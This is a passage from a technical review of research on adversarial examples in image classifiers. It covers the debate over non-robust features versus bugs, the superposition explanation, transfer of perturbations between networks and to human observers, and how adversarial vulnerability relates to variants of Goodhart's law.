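Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the most accurate classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction. They describe vulnerability as a mismatch between the L2 norm, which limits the attacker, and the measure of distance implied by the data. Training on worst-case perturbations makes the classifier behave as if the data varied more in every direction than it does, which matters most in directions where the data hardly varies. In the example, treating the second coordinate's variance as 0.02 instead of 0.0025 would reduce its weight from 40 to 5.

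### The replies of 2019

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with answers from its authors. Several of the comments included new experiments.

One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. For example, a feature might have a value of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is on average unrelated to them. An attack that moves the feature by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a weak correlation, which a network can learn from even though no person would see the change.

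A second comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), estimated the size of this effect using ten linear features from a robust model for CIFAR-10. A linear classifier trained on only those features of the random-target pictures reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set. The corresponding CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, though Goh uses 88%, which is the score for Restricted ImageNet. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, leaked robust features could explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 remaining points, about a quarter. The true share may be higher, since a non-linear model could extract more. With fixed targets, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there and considered the fixed-target result more secure.

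Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. Nakkiran added the loss for the correct class, averaged over ten other networks of the same design, to the usual loss of a targeted search. If the image shows a dog and the target is "frog", each step pushes the attacked network towards "frog" and keeps the other ten on "dog". A pattern that really predicts frogs would push the other ten towards "frog" too, so the search has to find a pattern specific to the attacked network.

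At a max-norm budget of 8/255, this search succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, almost as often as ordinary PGD. Its perturbations fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on these pictures scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned only the visible content.

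The same comment includes a replication with ordinary PGD, which supports the original claim less strongly than the original results did. The new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, it scored 33.2% and 27.3%, respectively. These results confirm that a network can learn from the perturbations even when the visible content indicates a different label. Which of the two it relies on more seems to depend on the network and the budget.

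Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile direction. Every picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by fitting the wrong labels.

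Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, used it to relabel the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified but mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that this and the relabelling experiment are both forms of distillation, in which a new model uses an old model's answers, including its errors, to recover what the old model learned.

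Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed distillation of features. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network can learn from that error an association that helps on the test set, because frogs often do appear against green. If the first network relied on patterns with no link to the classes, the second would learn nothing useful. Nakkiran's perturbed pictures support this reply, because their labels agree with the attacked network's answers just as fully, yet a network trained on them fails on ordinary pictures. Wallace's experiment does show that learning from wrong labels is not unusual, so the surprising part of the original result is that the useful patterns are in changes people can't see.

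Ilyas and his colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples too. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, although their paper's title suggests it, or that the dataset alone causes them. They claim that fixing the bugs in a network would not eliminate adversarial examples, since useful but fragile patterns would remain in the data.

### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help with anything except predicting labels. They used pictures made by the matching procedure, from both robust and ordinary networks, and trained new networks on them with three methods that don't use labels:

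- contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture in a similar way;
- masked image modelling, which hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in;
- diffusion, which trains the network to remove noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and compared its accuracy with the accuracy from ordinary pictures.

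On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 79% of the ordinary accuracy with the robust pictures and 43% with the non-robust ones. The lowest figure for any method with non-robust pictures was 31%. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. There, diffusion reached 86% with robust pictures and 14% with non-robust ones, while ordinary training with labels reached 88% and 65%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, not "real" features. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that the network links it to a label.

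The difference in accuracy is large, but the pictures explain some of it. A non-robust picture looks like an unrelated starting picture with a faint pattern added. A method trained to fill in missing patches or remove noise has to represent what takes up most of the picture, and the faint pattern barely affects its loss. Only training with labels gives that pattern any importance. The comparison with a backdoor is also imperfect, because nobody planted these patterns and they help to classify unaltered photographs. The experiment supports a narrower reading of Ilyas and colleagues' claim, in which non-robust features are real evidence about the label but describe the picture poorly.

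### Interference between stored features

A rival explanation is that adversarial examples result from how a network stores concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that networks store more concepts than this by using directions that overlap slightly, which it called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at the same time, but the paper suggested that they might make adversarial examples possible.

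An attacker can shift many concepts at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, with a typical overlap of 0.2 between any two. Shifting one other concept by 0.05 changes the reading for "dog" by 0.01, which is too little to matter. Shifting all 99 others by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the reading, raises it by about 1, as if a dog were fully present. These small changes to concepts inside the network add up in the same way as tiny changes to thousands of pixels.

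In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. Making features rarer in the data leads the model to store more of them. Across 30 such models, those that stored more features were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. Of two models they compared closely, the adversarially trained one had about half as much interference.

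For real networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody can count the features in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are models that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. On ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the more robust the network was, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations. About 126 features were active in the last stage for an ordinary picture, compared with about 351 for a picture perturbed with PGD. Gorton and Lewis take the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But a network that has stopped using non-robust features also has fewer features to store. Robustness would then reduce superposition as a by-product, and the result would fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues equally well.

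*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. In its artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so a program can check the label after any perturbation. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes the logits. The best perturbation can be calculated from the overlaps between the class directions, and the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it (1 would be a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct label.

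Stevinson and colleagues then tested photographs on vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the logits. When PGD made one of these networks call a truck a car, it also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps between the classes predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had only two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

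The second figure matters more for ordinary networks. A network for CIFAR-10 normally has hundreds of dimensions in its last layer, so its ten classes don't need to overlap, yet such networks are easy to fool. Using only two dimensions also reduced clean accuracy to 58.7%. Strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, can produce a similar effect without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions the network actually used dropped from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the weakest setting, overlaps between classes therefore explained little about the attack. Interference in earlier layers could still contribute, but these measurements don't cover it.

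### Do interpretable neurons count against superposition?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the evidence for superposition. Cammarata is a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, where Gorton and Lewis also worked on their paper. The essay re-examines InceptionV1, an early image network with a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this neuron as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata's explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata blames most of the confusion on the network's design and on weak tools, and reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. According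 to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

A study of language models from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests something similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

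These findings weaken one argument for the superposition account, which is that networks visibly store unrelated things in the same neurons. They don't refute the account, because superposition is supposed to cause little trouble on ordinary inputs. A neuron that rarely mixes concepts on ordinary text could still contribute to a large error when an attacker shifts thousands of neurons at once.

Similar caution applies to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. In that paper, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a language model raised the loss by just 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The other neurons evidently add little on ordinary text, but adversarial perturbations work by lining up contributions that are normally too small to matter.

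Some overlap is also mathematically unavoidable. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers, and 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, however easy the neurons are to interpret. A direct test would compare how easy it is to fool networks that have the same accuracy but differ in how much their neurons mix concepts. If the networks whose neurons mix concepts less were just as easy to fool, superposition between neurons' concepts could not be the main cause of the vulnerability.

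### What share of adversarial examples does each account explain?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples use predictive features. They call the rest adversarial bugs. These examples exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing predictive features.

Their measure builds on Nakkiran's idea that a real feature should affect other networks too. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. They then measured the distance between the averages for the original and perturbed pictures, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. They divided this distance by its typical value between unmodified pictures of the two classes, so a score of 0 means that the other networks' outputs barely changed, and 1 means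 that they changed as much as if the picture now showed the other class.

The two kinds of perturbation also respond differently to random changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures that PGD had perturbed at 16/255, and the network still gave the target label 95% of the time. When they did the same to pictures perturbed with Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the original label 86% of the time.

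The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1, the loosest of the three thresholds for a bug. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that applies worst-case perturbations to the weights instead of the pictures. Dashes mark budgets that the source tables don't cover for that kind of training.

| Max-norm budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
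|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, bugs make up nearly two thirds of the adversarial examples that PGD finds with a budget of one brightness level, and almost none with the usual budget of eight. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs but did not make the features more robust. The smallest change that altered the features was about 0.013 in the max norm, the same as with ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

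These are shares of the examples PGD finds, so they don't show how many bugs exist. At 8/255, where almost none of PGD's examples were bugs, Nakkiran's search found a bug for 98.6% of the pictures. PGD apparently follows predictive features when the budget is large enough to change them. A defence that removed every non-robust feature from such a network could therefore still leave most pictures open to attack.

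The measure may also overstate the share that belongs to features. Five networks with the same design and training method can have weaknesses in common that don't come from the data, and the measure would count these as features. Values between 0.1 and 1 probably include mixtures of both kinds, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two.

Nobody has a comparable percentage for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say that they can't quantify its contribution in real networks, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The percentage can't be worked out from Crawford and colleagues' figures, because interference could produce both bugs and features. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, when the data left the arrangement of the features to chance, a perturbation made for one network fooled another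 only 5% of the time, so most such examples would count as bugs. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, the rate was 98%, so examples produced by the same mechanism would count as features.

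## Do the same perturbations affect other models, and people?

Many perturbations computed for one network also affect networks with different weights, which researchers call transfer. This lets an attacker target a model whose weights are secret by computing the perturbation on a substitute. Transfer is also evidence that the cause is not a fault in one particular set of weights, since two models that make the same mistake presumably share something that produces it.

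### How far perturbations transfer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took six MNIST classifiers and, for each one, found perturbations that reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. They then tested the altered digits on the other five. Digits altered for a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a network with two layers of 100, while digits altered for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger one. Random noise of slightly greater size caused no errors in either network.

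The perturbations that transferred best to these two networks caused errors on 48.1% and 47% of the digits. They came from the least accurate of the six classifiers, a linear model with such a strong penalty on its weights that it got about 20% of ordinary digits wrong. They were also the largest of the six sets, with an average distortion of 0.14. Their size probably helped, although random noise about twice as large caused few errors.

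The researchers then split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. All three got about 2% of the unaltered test digits wrong. The table shows the effect of perturbations to the test digits that were computed on one of the first two networks.

| Network tested | Errors at original size (about 0.06) | Errors when enlarged to 0.1 | Errors from random noise of 0.1 |
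|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different design, same training digits | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, other training digits | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

At its original size, the perturbation barely affects the network trained on other digits. This is partly because the search looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the attacked network's decision boundary. Another network's boundary may lie slightly further in the same direction, in which case enlarging the perturbation carries the digit across it. But the result depends on which network the perturbations come from. Enlarged perturbations from the other network trained on the first half gave the network trained on the second half an error rate of only 22%.

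Transfer is much stronger when larger perturbations are allowed. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked only one of their twelve maxout networks with ε = 0.25, the combined answer of all twelve was wrong on 87.9% of the digits, almost as many as when they attacked the whole ensemble.

### Similar weights or shared features?

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with the linear account of adversarial examples. In this account, a perturbation made for one network also fools another if it is large enough and points partly in the direction of the other network's gradient. They proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data, and that this classifier's weights are much the same whichever part of the data it is trained on.

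This would also explain why different models often give the same wrong answer. To test it, the researchers altered digits to fool a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial-basis-function network. On digits that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the radial-basis network the figure was 54.3%. (Counting every digit that the maxout network got wrong, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%, but those mostly reflect how often each shallow model made a mistake at all.)

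The linear account predicts the gap between 84.6% and 54.3%, since the radial-basis network is much less linear. But 54.3% is far more than the 11% expected if models chose among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the radial-basis network's behaviour is partly linear too. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier would mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 more readily than for a 0. The experiment didn't control for this. The researchers said their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

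According to Ilyas and colleagues, two networks trained on similar photographs will probably use similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. To test this, the researchers trained five other architectures on the relabelled pictures whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified ordinary test pictures more accurately were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when given ordinary training instead. Five architectures are not many, and a design similar to the ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. But Nakkiran's specially constructed perturbations fit the pattern, since they hardly transferred and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

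The two accounts overlap, because a linear model's weights are themselves a feature learned from the data, but their predictions differ. The linear account predicts weaker transfer when one model is less linear, even if both have learned the same patterns. The feature account predicts weaker transfer when the models rely on different patterns, even if both are equally linear. For instance, if Li and colleagues are right that non-robust features are shortcuts for training with labels, perturbations should transfer poorly to networks trained without labels. Neither account predicts transfer for perturbations that exploit leftover random weights, because those weights differ between networks.

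### When transfer fails

The way a network was trained makes a large difference. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from pictures perturbed by up to 2/255. They used an attack designed to transfer between architectures to compute perturbations of up to 16/255 for 2,000 photographs. They computed these on four small networks of each kind and tested them on eight larger networks of each kind.

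| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained networks in the collection were between 50% and 72% accurate on unaltered photographs, so perturbations from ordinary networks did them fairly limited damage. Perturbations from other adversarially trained networks were far more harmful. This fits the feature account, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, which leaves perturbations aimed at those patterns with less to act on. The robust patterns that remain are probably similar across adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels influenced the answer for a picture of an ostrich. An adversarially trained network depended mainly on the head,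 body and legs, while an ordinary network of the same design depended more on feather texture and patches of background.

Perturbations also transferred well between some ordinary networks of the same family, such as a smaller and a larger DenseNet. The linear account could explain this, since networks with related designs may learn similar weights, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the table's two columns.

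A second kind of failure to transfer occurs when the attacker changes a network's internal activations instead of the picture. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of why this happens. Suppose a network computes a list of H activations, φ(x), from a picture x, and its output is the dot product w·φ(x). Now make a second network by rotating the activations and rotating w to match. Both networks give the same output for every picture, so any perturbation of the picture affects them identically.

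If the perturbation is instead added directly to the activations, the most damaging one for the original network points along w. In the rotated network, its effect is multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. For a random rotation, cos θ averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, or about 0.04 for H = 512 activations. The perturbation is as likely to push the output the right way as the wrong way.

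Gupta and colleagues then trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the pictures worked about as often, or slightly less often, on networks that hadn't been used to find them. Perturbations of the activations mostly failed on those networks, apart from occasional successes in the first layer. The perturbations were allowed to be larger than usual, so these results don't measure how well invisible changes transfer. But they suggest that networks can share adversarial examples even if they store nothing in the same way, as long as they compute similar answers from the pixels.

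### People who see the picture briefly

Nobody can compute a person's input gradient, so experiments on people have to rely on transfer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A rapid series of random black-and-white patterns followed, which cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

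The researchers computed the perturbations on ten convolutional networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its match with the picture. These upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two networks that had not been used to compute them on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

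People made more mistakes with the matching perturbation than with the inverted one. Elsayed and colleagues counted each participant separately for each pair of labels, and accuracy was lower with the matching perturbation in 61 of these 91 cases. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives the size of the effect for what appear to be the same participants. The error rate rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

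Some of these errors might occur only because the perturbation hides a useful part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also asked participants to choose between "cat" and "dog" for pictures that matched neither, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Participants chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance. The perturbation was slightly stronger in this test, at 40 levels.

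With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues still found a small difference when 50 people sorted cats from dogs at their own pace. The participants were wrong on 13.5% of pictures with the matching perturbation and 8.9% of those with the control. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may come from hidden detail.

### Faint perturbations and unlimited time

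Veerabadran and colleagues designed further experiments to detect much weaker influences. Participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions had the same visible content, so participants couldn't use it to choose between them. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, a range that includes the limits usually used to test networks.

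The three main experiments had between 389 and 396 participants each. In the first, both versions showed a member of the class that participants were asked about, but one was perturbed to be more typical of that class for the networks and the other to be less typical. In the second, one version had a perturbation towards a different class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. In the third, the two versions had perturbations towards different classes, and the question varied. A participant might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

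People chose the version that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two, averaged over the four budgets, where chance is 50%. At the smallest budget in the third experiment, people chose the favoured version 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time at that budget.

Each experiment has a weakness on its own. A perturbation could make a cat look more typical just by sharpening the picture, or people might pick whichever version looks more distorted. The third experiment addresses both objections, because participants' choices between the same two pictures changed with the question. Its weakness is that the question makes little sense, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

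The results also give some support to the idea that perturbations contain real information about the classes. In a separate comparison, people chose perturbations from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture, over those from a convolutional network about 61% of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of these edges.

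People therefore seem to detect some of the faint patterns that networks use, but give them very little weight when they can also see what the picture shows. They made relatively few mistakes when naming single pictures, even at 16 levels. A network that labels an almost unchanged picture of a cat as a truck is still wrong, even if people would choose that picture as slightly more truck-like than another.

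### Robust networks can change what people see

Perturbations affect people far more when they come from an adversarially trained network and are allowed to be larger. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed perturbed photographs to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each. Participants then chose among nine kinds of animal.

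The largest L2 budget in their main comparison was 30. For an ImageNet-sized picture, this is a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per value. The change is visible but much smaller than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of the same size left people's answers largely unchanged, as did perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50. Perturbations from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 kept people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

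Gaziv and colleagues found little difference between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain these results. People were still harder to influence than networks, and typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted to the same degree.

Under Petersen and Zech's definition, many of these pictures are not adversarial examples for the robust network, because if it answers "frog" and people now see a frog, the answer meets the outside criterion. In Awad and colleagues' comparison, some perturbations from adversarially trained networks may also have altered what the pictures visibly showed, since the budget of 16/255 allows an L2 change of up to 24 in an ImageNet picture, not far below 30. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with a max-norm budget,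 as Awad and colleagues' were, influenced people less.

More recent work finds that robust networks only partly resemble people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated the pictures that most strongly activated a network's class outputs, and people recognised those from a robust network more easily than those from an ordinary one. The study also searched for very different pictures that the robust network treated as equivalent, but neither people nor other networks could fully interpret them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar advantage for robust networks, using models fitted to brain scans. It does not establish how real brains respond to the perturbations.

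*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports the most severe test so far. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

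The average of about 50% follows from the design, since the two networks always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. The comparison between the four networks is more informative. None did better than the others, whereas in a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored about 86%. Another 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison with people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks among the 17 were not noticeably closer to people.

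These pictures aren't small changes to photographs, so they don't contradict Gaziv and colleagues' results. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures. Further away, two robust networks can have quite different decision boundaries.

### Is human judgement a fixed standard?

Within the usual small budgets, researchers can safely treat the original photograph's label as the correct answer for the perturbed one. At Gaziv and colleagues' largest budget, most people no longer give that label, so researchers who test a network with changes that large have to ask people to label the perturbed photographs.

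How often people agree with a machine's wrong label depends on how they are tested. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people could often anticipate the wrong label, even for pictures that looked like television static. A year later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, for instance when only one of the available labels matched the colours in the picture. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

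Nobody has tested people as thoroughly as networks. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with enough time weren't fooled. The brain has feedback connections that their networks lacked, and these may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that a search on such networks doesn't find. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations, because every perturbation came from a search on a network and not on the person looking at the picture. The results can therefore overestimate how robust people are but can't underestimate it, as with a network tested only against weak attacks.

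## How can a model pass its test and still fail the criterion?

One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined is a standard network with no defence. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy is 0% at the usual budget of 8/255. These figures measure different things, and neither measures whether the network agrees with a person on every picture.

### Average error, worst-case error and the outside criterion

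As in Petersen and Zech's definition, let h(x) be the network's answer for a picture x and g(x) the label a person would give. Let y be the label recorded in the dataset. The average test error is the probability of a wrong answer on a picture from the same source as the training pictures:

average error = P[h(x) ≠ y].

The worst-case error is the probability that such a picture has a wrong answer anywhere within the budget:

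worst-case error = P[h(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

Clean accuracy is 100% minus the average error, and robust accuracy is 100% minus the worst-case error. The worst-case error can't be smaller than the average error, because δ = 0 is always within the budget.

The outside criterion is stricter because it requires h(x) = g(x) for every picture in which a person would see one of the classes, including pictures that would never turn up in the dataset. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the goal of robust classification. If a person would see none of the classes, g returns "none". Most classifiers can't return "none", so the best they can do is spread their probability evenly across the classes.

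The network labels 9,478 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures correctly. Each of these has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours, meaning pictures within the budget, and the clean test checks only the original. Robust accuracy is 0% if the network mislabels at least one neighbour of every correctly labelled picture. Even if it mislabelled only one neighbour in 10¹⁰⁰, each picture would still have about 10³⁶⁸⁰ adversarial examples, and random sampling would never find one.

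The clean test used 10,000 pictures, so the sampling error on its 94.78% result is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But that margin assumes that the test pictures were chosen without regard to the network's answers. A search for adversarial examples uses the network's own loss to find pictures that the network gets wrong, so the 94.78% doesn't show how often such a search will succeed.

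### Which form of Goodhart's law is this?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who wants to achieve a goal G but can only act on a proxy M. Selecting strongly for M can then destroy the relationship between M and G. For a classifier, M could be the score for "frog" and G whether a person would see a frog. The paper distinguishes four variants:

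- Regressional: M equals G plus random error, so cases with a very high M tend to have a large error as well as a large G.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Either it was only an approximation to begin with, or a different process operates there.
- Causal: someone raises M in a way that doesn't affect G.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the regulator's reliance on M.

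The regressional variant is too mild to describe adversarial examples, because a higher M still predicts a higher G. If G and the error vary equally around zero, a case with an M of 4 has an expected G of only 2, but that is still more than the 1.5 expected from a case with an M of 3. In contrast, when a search raises the frog score of a cat photograph from 1% to 99%, the picture is no closer to showing a frog.

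The extremal variant fits better. The network learned how the score relates to the label from ordinary pictures, and the search moves to pictures where the training data hardly constrained the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this variant to extrapolation and notes that typical cases avoid it, which is why an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem. The fit is loose in one respect, because "extremal" refers to extreme values of the proxy. An adversarial example with a frog score of 99% is an unusual picture, but many pictures of real frogs score at least as high.

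Someone who sorted ordinary photographs by their frog score and kept the highest would get mostly frogs. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post that Manheim and Garrabrant's paper expands, says that in the causal variant the problem appears when one intervenes to raise the proxy, but not when one only selects among existing cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from learned rewards. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, making an answer longer doesn't make it better. Non-robust features work the same way, since adding a faint pattern that often accompanies frogs doesn't put a frog in the picture. The perturbations that Crawford and colleagues call bugs are closer to the extremal variant, because they don't correspond to any pattern in ordinary pictures of frogs.

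The adversarial variant doesn't cover every adversarial example, because it requires a second party, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter, and an adversarial example can exist without one. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that an adversary often works by bringing about one of the other variants, so the spammer may be exploiting an extremal or causal weakness the filter already had.

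El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. Average test error contains almost no information about that tail, because a mistake too rare to occur among 10,000 test pictures doesn't affect the average.

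### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a bell curve with a mean of ηy and a variance of 1.

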